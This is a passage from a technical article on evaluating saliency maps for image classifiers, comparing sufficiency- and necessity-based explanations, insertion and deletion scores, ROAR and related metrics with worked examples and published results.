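Suppose the best set has Δ_uni = ε. Distances are never negative, so α · Δ_suf is at most ε, and Δ_suf is at most ε/α. Likewise, Δ_nec is at most ε/(1 − α). If ε = 0.05 and α = 0.5, both distances are at most 0.1. If α is 0.9 instead, Δ_suf is at most 0.056 and Δ_nec is at most 0.5, so the guarantee for necessity is very weak.

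We can test the measure on the five-patch image. Suppose the output is 0.95 if at least one group of patches is fully visible and 0.02 otherwise.

| Set | Δ_suf | Δ_nec | Δ_uni, α = 0.9 | Δ_uni, α = 0.5 | Δ_uni, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0.93 | 0.093 | 0.465 | 0.837 |
| {1, 3} | 0.93 | 0 | 0.837 | 0.465 | 0.093 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the limit on size matters more than the weight α. If only two patches are allowed, α determines only which condition the best set violates. At α = 0.9, {1, 2} has a seemingly good value of 0.093, even though hiding it doesn't change the output at all. With three patches, {1, 2, 3} meets both conditions perfectly for every α.

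In experiments on tables of data with ten features, Bharti and colleagues found that both can matter. When they allowed three features, the chosen set changed steadily as α increased. When they allowed nine, on artificial data, the set changed little until α exceeded 0.8, then changed sharply. In a second table, used to predict people's incomes, sets of nine changed much as sets of three did.

They also prove a theorem about size. Suppose a super-sufficient set has τ₁ features and a super-necessary set has τ₂, and both meet their conditions to within ε, which must be less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline. Then there is a set S with Δ_uni ≤ ε and

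max(τ₁, τ₂) ≤ |S| < τ₁ + τ₂

The proof takes the union of the two sets. A super-sufficient or super-necessary set keeps that property when features are added, so the union has both properties. Because the two sets overlap, the size of the union is less than the sum of their sizes. In the five-patch image, the union of {1, 2} and {1, 3} is {1, 2, 3}, and 2 ≤ 3 < 4. If one set contains the other, the union is the larger set.

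The combined set in the theorem isn't always the smallest set that is both sufficient and destroying. In the additive image with weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 6/12, {1, 4} is an SSR and {1, 3} is an SDR. Their union has three patches, but {1, 2} is both sufficient and destroying with only two.

### The link to Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the result of a joint effort among the players. If the players join one at a time, each player's share is how much it improves the result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. Bharti and colleagues treat S and the rest of the image as two players, so there are only two orders.

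Suppose the blank image scores 0.02. Revealing the seal's face first raises the score from 0.02 to 0.92, a gain of 0.90. Revealing it last raises the score from 0.60 to 0.97, a gain of 0.37. The face's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.635. The first gain is large if the face is sufficient, and the second is large if the classifier needs the face.

Bharti and colleagues prove that the Shapley value of S is at least the distance between the original output and the baseline, minus Δ_uni. For the face, Δ_suf is 0.05 and Δ_nec is 0.58. With α = 0.5, Δ_uni is 0.315, so the lower bound is 0.95 − 0.315 = 0.635, which equals the Shapley value in this case. A set with a small Δ_uni is therefore guaranteed a large Shapley value.

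The theorem is stated for any α, but its proof weights each condition by one half, and the result can fail for other weights. In the five-patch image, for example, setting α = 0.9 gives a lower limit of 0.93 − 0.093 = 0.837 for the Shapley value of {1, 2}, which is actually 0.465.

Both definitions also have a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose the model outputs the true probability of the label given the image, and we fill hidden pixels by sampling from their true distribution given the visible ones. If S is sufficient, the rest of the image adds almost no information about the label once S is known. If S is necessary, the probability of the label given only the rest of the image is close to the label's overall frequency. Real classifiers and generators meet these assumptions only approximately.

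### Haemorrhages and smiles

Bharti and colleagues tested the combined measure on 20 brain scans in which a ResNet18 had detected a haemorrhage. For each scan, they computed masks by gradient descent with α = 1, 0.5 and 0, and replaced hidden pixels with the average training image.

In the scans shown, the sufficient masks marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The necessary masks included at least part of every haemorrhage. In one scan, the sufficient mask marked only the bleeding in the left frontal lobe, while the necessary mask marked the bleeding on both sides. A doctor who saw only the sufficient mask might think the network had missed the bleeding on the right.

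For these scans, requiring both conditions (α = 0.5) gave nearly the same masks as requiring necessity alone. This fits the size theorem, because the sufficient masks lay approximately inside the necessary ones.

Hiding the marked areas in that scan lowered the output to about 0.64, the same as for the average image, so the mask met the paper's definition of necessity. But if any output above 0.5 counts as a haemorrhage, the masked scan would still be classified as positive, and so would the average image. Under the same-class rule, the mask would not be destroying and the SSR would be empty.

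The team also tested four existing saliency methods. Many of the maps contained sufficient sets, but none contained necessary ones. The comparison favours the new masks because they were optimised for the same distances that the test measures, but it does show that an ordinary method's map can easily miss evidence that would keep the output high.

A second experiment used photographs of celebrities and a ResNet18 that detects smiles with about 94% accuracy. Bharti and colleagues trained one masking network for sufficiency and another for necessity, then examined 100 photographs of smiling people. The sufficient masks marked only the smile. When a generative model replaced everything else, the classifier still detected a smile. But when the generative model replaced only the smile, it consistently produced a new smile that matched the rest of the face, so the mask was not necessary.

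The necessary masks also covered other features, mainly the dimples and eyes. When these were hidden too, half of the generated faces had no smile. The necessary masks were also more sufficient than the masks trained for sufficiency, apparently because they were slightly larger.

It isn't clear that the classifier uses the eyes and dimples. They may have had to be masked only because the generator can infer a smile from them. If so, the larger masks would show which parts of a face predict a smile, even if the classifier uses only the mouth. With a plain grey fill, hiding the mouth might have been enough. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement determines what the explanations look like, and leave how to choose it to future work.

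### Complete regions in three networks

Kelly and Chockler searched for complete regions using three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three collections of photographs (ImageNet, PascalVOC and ECSSD). Their program ranks the pixels by responsibility, then reveals the highest-ranked pixels on a blank image while hiding the same pixels in the original. The search stops when the network assigns the original class to the revealed pixels with enough confidence and a different class to the edited original.

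In the five-patch image, this gives the two face patches and one of the others, which is a smallest complete region. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest region, because it only tests sets from the top of a single ranking.

They also define a 1-complete region, which must produce the same confidence as the full photograph, to four decimal places by default. The program adds pixels with low responsibility if a complete region's confidence is too high, and pixels with high responsibility if it is too low. They call the added pixels adjustment pixels.

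| Method used to rank pixels | Average sufficient region | Average 1-complete region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 4% of the image | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% for ResNet50, 61% for Swin_t | 59% |

Much of the increase in the last column may come from matching the full image's confidence exactly, so the large regions don't mean that the networks need half of each photograph. In the washbasin photograph, a complete region scored higher than the full image, and to bring the confidence back down, the program had to add pixels until the region covered 82% of the photograph. The sizes varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 14,000 to 15,500 pixels, or about 30% of a 224 × 224 image.

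Ordinary complete regions also became smaller when Kelly and Chockler required only half of the original confidence, but the program then needed more adjustment pixels to match the original score. ResNet50 generally had the smallest complete regions of the three networks.

Hiding a complete region changes the predicted class, and the new class can show what the region contributed. With that region hidden, the network classified the ladybug photograph as "leaf beetle" and the washbasin photograph as "toilet seat". It classified a colobus monkey as a guenon, another kind of monkey, after the program hid an area that included the muzzle. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network used the muzzle to tell the two kinds apart, while the rest of the photograph was enough to identify a monkey.

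The old and new classes were generally not far apart, measured by the number of steps between them in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. But in a photograph that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, the new class was "moped", with a confidence of 0.13. The program hides pixels by setting them to a constant value, so the shape of the hole may also influence the new class. Repeating the test with other fills would show whether the label "toilet seat" depends on what remains in the photograph or on the hole itself.

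### Using complete regions to edit medical images

In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues used both kinds of region to generate counterfactual medical images. Such an image shows how a scan classified as healthy would have to change for the classifier to report a disease. Other methods usually train a generative model to make these changes, which makes it hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator.

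Their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased and collects the pixel values in a sufficient or complete region that ReX has computed for that scan. It then moves each pixel in a small rectangle of the healthy scan step by step towards the nearest of these values until the classifier's label changes. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had all labelled healthy or benign, correctly or not. Complete regions gave the best results when the edited image had to stay close to the original, succeeding for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs at a strict limit on the difference. When larger changes were allowed, two generative methods and a version that pasted in whole complete regions did better on the skin photographs, but they often altered the image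 substantially.

Complete regions are generally larger than sufficient ones, so they probably supply a wider range of pixel values. But the method discards the arrangement of these pixels, so its success doesn't show that complete regions better explain the original diagnosis. The method also depends on a varied collection of diseased scans. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors find the edited images useful.

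## Judging a saliency map against both criteria

Most saliency methods give each pixel a number instead of searching for a region, so we have to turn these numbers into a region before we can test whether it is sufficient or destroying.

### From a graded map to a region

The simplest way to turn a saliency map into a region is to keep every pixel whose value exceeds a cut-off. Dabkowski and Gal used a cut-off of 0.5 for their masks. But the resulting region depends on the scale of the map. If we square all the values, the order of the pixels stays the same, but a pixel's value of 0.6 becomes 0.36, so that pixel is no longer in the region.

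One can also scale the cut-off to the map's average value or keep a fixed share of the pixels, and this choice can change which method looks better. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, cut maps in all three ways and compared the resulting regions with the objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With a fixed cut-off, the Integrated Gradients method missed the object in 44% of the photographs and the Excitation Backprop method missed it in 48%. With a cut-off scaled to the average, Integrated Gradients missed 48% and Excitation Backprop 44%. They also kept only the largest connected piece of each region, which would discard one of the animals in a photograph with a seal in each half.

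We can avoid choosing a cut-off by testing every one. Sorting the patches from highest to lowest value gives a series of nested regions: the top patch, the top two, and so on. An image with 49 patches gives 50 regions, including the empty one and the whole image. A mask of zeros and ones gives only one region besides those two. We can still rank the mask's pixels, but the order within the region is arbitrary.

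### The 2017 saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a metric for a single region. They crop the image to the smallest rectangle around it, as in their test without replacement pixels, and calculate

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class for the crop. Lower values are better. For example, a rectangle that covers a quarter of the image and scores 0.8 gets log(0.25) − log(0.8) = −1.39 + 0.22 ≈ −1.16. The minimum of 0.05 keeps the metric stable for tiny regions, but it also means that a rectangle covering 1% of the image gets no more credit than one covering 5%.

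"Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers" calls the metric almost a direct translation of the SSR, but the metric has no threshold for a confident classification. Halving the area makes up for halving the probability. A rectangle with an area of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2 scores −1.39, which is better than −1.16, even though the classification is not confident.

The table shows their results for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, averaged over many photographs. The localisation error is the percentage of photographs for which a method's rectangle doesn't match the object.

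| Region | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes that people drew around the object | 0.284 | 0% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masks | 0.318 | 36.9% |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.415 | 39.0% |
| Gradient map | 0.451 | 41.7% |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 | 46.3% |
| Whole image | 1.366 | 59.7% |

For the whole image, log(a) is 0, so 1.366 is the average of −log(p). The central box has a log(a) of −0.69, so its average of −log(p) must be about 1.34. The classifier was therefore hardly more confident on the central crop, and nearly all of the improvement from 1.366 to 0.645 comes from the smaller area.

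The metric tests only sufficiency, because its formula doesn't use the rest of the image. Dabkowski and Gal trained their masks to be both sufficient and destroying, but the table can't show whether the masks are destroying.

The rectangle also penalises evidence that is spread out. Suppose a photograph shows two seals at opposite ends. A map that marks only the left seal might need a rectangle covering 10% of the image, which scores 0.93 and gives a metric of −2.23. A map that marks both seals might need a rectangle covering 90%, which scores 0.97 and gives a metric of only −0.07. If either seal is sufficient alone, only the second map marks a destroying region, but the first map gets a much better metric value.

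### Why overlap with the object tests neither criterion

Dabkowski and Gal measured localisation error by comparing the rectangle around each mask with the boxes that people had drawn. A rectangle counts as correct if its overlap with one of these boxes is more than half of the total area the two cover. The central box had an error of 46.3%, lower than two of the published saliency methods in their comparison (48.1% and 57.8%). Its position depends on neither the photograph nor the classifier, but it can still score well because many ImageNet photographs have a large object in the middle.

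This test never runs the classifier on an edited image, so it can't show whether a region is sufficient or destroying. It can also penalise a correct map, as with the polar bears and the snow. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko make the same point in *RISE* (2018) about a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road.

The pointing game, another common test, checks only whether the highest value in the map lies inside the object's box. In Elliott and colleagues' experiments, always choosing the centre of the image succeeded 69.6% of the time, and still succeeded 42.4% of the time on a harder set with smaller objects and a distracting second class.

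Overlap is the right measure if the aim is to find objects without training on boxes. It can also be indirect evidence about a saliency map if other tests have already shown that the classifier relies on the object itself.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on human boxes, so they proposed two scores based on the ranking of the pixels.

For the deletion score:

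1. Run the classifier on the full image and record the probability of the class.
2. Replace the most salient pixels with a constant colour and run the classifier again.
3. Repeat with the next most salient pixels until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve. A small area is good.

For the insertion score, the procedure starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again from most to least salient. A large area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability rises early.

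The two scores use different reference images. When Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels on a plain background, the outline of the restored area could mislead the classifier. For example, an oval piece of any photograph might look like a balloon. This happens less with a blurred background, so they used blur for insertion. They didn't use it for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in the detail missing from a small blurred area using the rest of the image. The disadvantage of using two reference images instead of one is that the tests are no longer exact complements.

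The RISE paper uses the scores to evaluate its own method, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times. A pixel's value is the average class probability over the versions in which that pixel is visible. The paper compares RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME, and a method that slides a grey square over the image.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
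| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scored best in all four columns. Petsiuk and colleagues report better scores for ResNet50, which they expected because it is the better classifier. This is true only for insertion, as all four methods have better (lower) deletion scores on VGG16. A network that loses confidence more easily gives a better deletion score for a map of the same quality, so neither score is suitable for comparing maps across networks.

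The area under the insertion curve is also a poor guide to when a region first becomes sufficient. Suppose that with map A, the score rises to 0.85 once 5% of the image is visible, but reaches 0.95 only at 60%. With map B, the score stays at 0 until 20% is visible, then jumps to 0.95. If the score is otherwise constant, the areas are 0.85 and 0.76, so A has the better insertion score. But at a threshold of 0.9, B's region is sufficient at 20% and A's only at 60%.

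### No ranking is best at both

The conflict between the SSR and the SDR carries over to the insertion and deletion tests. In the five-patch image of a seal, patches 1 and 2 are sufficient together, as are patches 3, 4 and 5. The score is 1 if at least one complete group is visible and 0 otherwise, and both tests use the same reference image. The table shows the score after each step for two rankings.

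| Ranking and test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, insertion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/6 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |

The first ranking has the best possible insertion score because no single patch is sufficient. The second has the best possible deletion score because hiding one patch is never enough. No ranking can achieve both scores, for the same reason that none can give both the SSR and an SDR.

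Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives 1/6 for both rankings, so the difference doesn't distinguish them. For a monotone classifier whose score is always 0 or 1, if a ranking of n patches first gives a sufficient region at size s and a destroying region at size d, its insertion score is (n + 1 − s)/(n + 1) and its deletion score is d/(n + 1). The difference is 1 − (s + d)/(n + 1), which for a given n depends only on s + d, and s + d is 5 for both rankings.

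RISE would produce the first ranking. If each patch is visible half the time, the average score is 9/16 when patch 1 is visible, the same for patch 2, and 7/16 for each of patches 3, 4 and 5. So on this image, RISE has the best insertion score but not the best deletion score.

Elliott and colleagues found a similar conflict in a real network, a version of VGG19. They make a tiny change to the photograph that changes the class the network assigns, and use the size of the change at each pixel as the saliency map. They can then blur the map, which spreads high values to neighbouring pixels. The last column shows the difference between the two scores.

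| Width of blur | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion − deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Blurring the map improved its insertion score but worsened its deletion score. Without blur, the map had the best deletion score of all the methods tested, but its insertion score was lower than most. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so the improvement must come from the shape of the regions. Removing scattered pixels is probably an effective way to break up an image, while compact patches are easier to recognise on a blurred background. At blur widths of 1 and above, both scores change, but the difference between them hardly does.

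One baseline didn't use the classifier. It gave each pixel a value based on how much the pixel changed when the photograph was blurred, which mostly marks fine detail. This baseline scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion, compared with 0.19 and 0.51 for the gradient map. A map can therefore do moderately well on both tests without containing any information about the particular classifier.

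### Whether the metrics agree

Metrics that measure the same quality should mostly agree about which maps are good. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

Their main metric, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average loss of confidence over the first L removals. For example, if the score starts at 0.97 and falls to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, the losses are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.57, and their sum divided by L + 1 = 4 is about 0.23. Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in two orders. Removing the most relevant pixels first tests destruction, so a good map should produce a large loss. A good map should produce only a small loss when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because this order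 tests whether the remaining pixels are still sufficient.

The two removal orders gave opposite rankings of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. But replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast without erasing the edge, so these maps do badly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first. Second, SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input give some pixels negative values, meaning that those pixels count against the class. Removing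 them first should raise the score, but 59% of the images already scored above 0.99, so there was little room for it to rise. For images that scored 0.8 or less, these two methods did better than random removal.

The reversal therefore doesn't show that the methods found SSRs or SDRs. After 100 removals in the second order, 924 pixels are still visible, so the test only shows whether the remaining 90% of the image is sufficient. A method could pass it and still be poor at finding a small sufficient region.

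They also checked whether each metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often consider a metric unreliable if its α is below 0.65. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the metric consistently ranked low. So the method with the best average score may not produce the best map for a particular image.

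Across images, each method's losses in the two orders were positively correlated, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A large loss is good in one order and bad in the other, so a positive correlation means that a map that does well on one test tends to do badly on the other. This is probably because some images lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed, which makes any map of them look good at destruction and bad at sufficiency.

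Changing only the replacement colour, from the average to random colours, also changed the rankings. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the drop in the model's confidence during such tests to isolated replaced pixels, which make the images unlike the training data. A map of scattered pixels can therefore get a good deletion score even if the model didn't rely on those pixels.

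Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on small images, so they stress that their results show metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Metrics also disagreed in *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024), which adapted six methods to video. LIME did best on deletion and insertion, with deletion scores up to 31% lower and insertion scores up to 30% higher than other methods. RISE did best on average drop, which usually means the loss of confidence when the map itself is used as the mask. The best method therefore differed between insertion and average drop, although both concern sufficiency. All six methods did poorly at locating the relevant objects or people, scoring at most 53% on the pointing game and below 20% on measures of overlap.

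*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of Tomsett and colleagues' checks, points out that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. For example, overlap with a box could rank saliency methods the same way on every image and still test neither criterion.

### Retraining the classifier

A score can fall because the edited image is unlike the training images, even if the removed pixels contained no evidence. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to rule this out with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a saliency map for every training image, remove the most salient pixels, and train a new network on the edited images. Missing pixels are normal in its training data, so if its accuracy is still much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels must have contained useful information.

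Because ROAR retrains the network, it tests whether the removed pixels contain information that any retrained network would need, while the SDR concerns one trained classifier. Suppose every photograph contains two seals, the original classifier uses only the left one, and the maps correctly mark it. The retrained network can learn to recognise the right seal and remain accurate, so the maps score badly. ROAR also evaluates a method rather than a single map, and it requires training many networks.

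There is a further problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the shape of the hole can reveal the class. They analyse this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For the edited image x′, the class C and the mask M, they derive

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

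The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the part of the mask's information that can't be recovered from the edited image.

They give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. If both are equally likely and a perfect map removes exactly the object, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0 bits. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second is 1 bit. If the hole is filled with a colour that appears nowhere else, its position is visible and the third term is 0. The total is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the new network can classify every image correctly from the hole's position, so the map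 seems to have removed nothing important. If the fill hides the hole perfectly, the third term is 1 bit, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the new network can only guess.

This leak can make the two removal orders give conflicting results even when the evidence is simple, because it raises accuracy. That lowers a map's score when the most relevant pixels are removed first, since accuracy should fall, and improves it when the least relevant are removed first, since accuracy should stay high.

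Rong and colleagues' own framework, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the holes using noisy linear imputation, which makes the mask harder to detect. With this fill, the results depended much less on the removal order. They also found that skipping the retraining saves up to 99% of the computation without significantly changing the results. Without retraining, the test also uses the original classifier, which is an advantage for anyone interested in the SSR or the SDR.

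### Joining both orders and removing real parts

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, start from the same disagreements. Removed pixels can be filled with anything from an average colour to generated content, and the choice affects which saliency method appears best. Their measure, the symmetric relevance gain, combines the results for both removal orders.

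A good argument for combining the insertion and deletion scores is that their difference can be less sensitive to the fill than either score alone. Suppose a blurred fill leaves some evidence visible and so raises the score of every partly hidden image by 0.1. If both tests use this fill, the insertion and deletion scores rise by about the same amount, so their difference hardly changes.

But combining the scores can hide how a map fails. As the five-patch image shows, a measure that uses only the difference can't distinguish a map that finds the SSR from one that finds an SDR. Such a measure is more useful for choosing a method for general use than for interpreting a particular map.

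With artificial images, one can remove parts of an object instead of pixels. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of synthetic birds that can be generated without chosen body parts, so a bird without a beak is a complete picture with no hole to fill. An exact search would also be possible, because a bird with five removable parts has only 32 versions. One could test them all, find the smallest sufficient and smallest destroying sets of parts, and compare them with a saliency map. However, a method that works on synthetic birds may not work as well on photographs.

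### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations use more metrics, but they don't necessarily test both criteria. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) compared ten metrics on five saliency methods and three collections of satellite and aerial images, with the metrics grouped into five categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and randomisation. Insertion and deletion scores both measure faithfulness, so a comparison can cover all five categories and still test only one of the two criteria.

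*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes an explanation as more successful when removing the most relevant pixels first gives a smaller area under the curve. This is the deletion score, which rewards a map only for finding destroying regions. For RISE maps of tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends either insertion and deletion scores or ROAR, along with a check that the maps overlap with regions experts have marked. The choice matters because insertion and deletion scores test the original classifier, while ROAR tests retrained ones.

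*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly advises researchers to use several metrics and report where the results differ, but the differences are much easier to interpret if we know which metrics test sufficiency and which test destruction.

The evaluation in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* comes closest to keeping the two criteria apart. The researchers scaled each map from 0 to 1, cut it at many thresholds, and plotted sufficiency, necessity and size separately. A single threshold would have hidden a difference between methods on the brain scans. Many methods gave small sufficient sets at thresholds below 0.1, but above 0.1 only the masks optimised for sufficiency, alone or together with necessity, remained both sufficient and small.

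### A two-sided report

The following scheme is a synthesis of these studies and the two definitions, not an established standard. For a given map, class and threshold, a report would contain:

- **First sufficient size.** The smallest number of top-ranked patches that is sufficient when everything else is hidden.
- **First destroying size.** The smallest number of top-ranked patches whose removal lowers the score below the threshold.
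- **Best sizes from a direct search.** The smallest sufficient and destroying regions that a search program can find without using the map.
- **Other reference images.** The same four sizes with at least one other fill.

The search results give only upper limits on the sizes of the SSR and SDR, but they help show whether a large region is due to the map or the photograph. Because the classifier may not be monotone, the report should also state whether the top-ranked region remains sufficient as more patches are added, and whether it remains a destroying region as more are removed from the image.

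For the five-patch image, the report would separate the two rankings that insertion minus deletion couldn't:

| Ranking | First sufficient size | First destroying size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Best possible | 2 | 2 |

For a monotone classifier, the larger of the two sizes is the size at which the top-ranked region first becomes complete. It is 3 for both rankings.

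For a photograph with 49 patches and a threshold of 0.9, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reference image | Map first suffices | Best sufficient region found | Map first destroys | Best destroying region found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey | 9 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Blurred copy | 6 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Generated content | 4 | 3 | 27 | 11 |

The sizes vary with the reference image used as fill, but with every one the map needs at most 1.5 times as many patches as the best sufficient region the search found, and more than twice as many as the best destroying region. The map is therefore fairly good at showing which patches are enough for the classification, but much worse at showing which patches destroy it when replaced.

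Testing the map takes only 98 runs of the classifier per reference image. These runs cover revealing and removing the 49 patches one at a time, including one run each for the full and the blank image. The direct search uses nearly all the computation.

The five-patch destroying region found with the grey fill may be an artefact. We can check this by hiding the same patches with the blurred copy and then with generated content, which takes two more runs. If the score stays above 0.9 both times, either the grey squares themselves caused the earlier drop or the other two fills restored some of the evidence.
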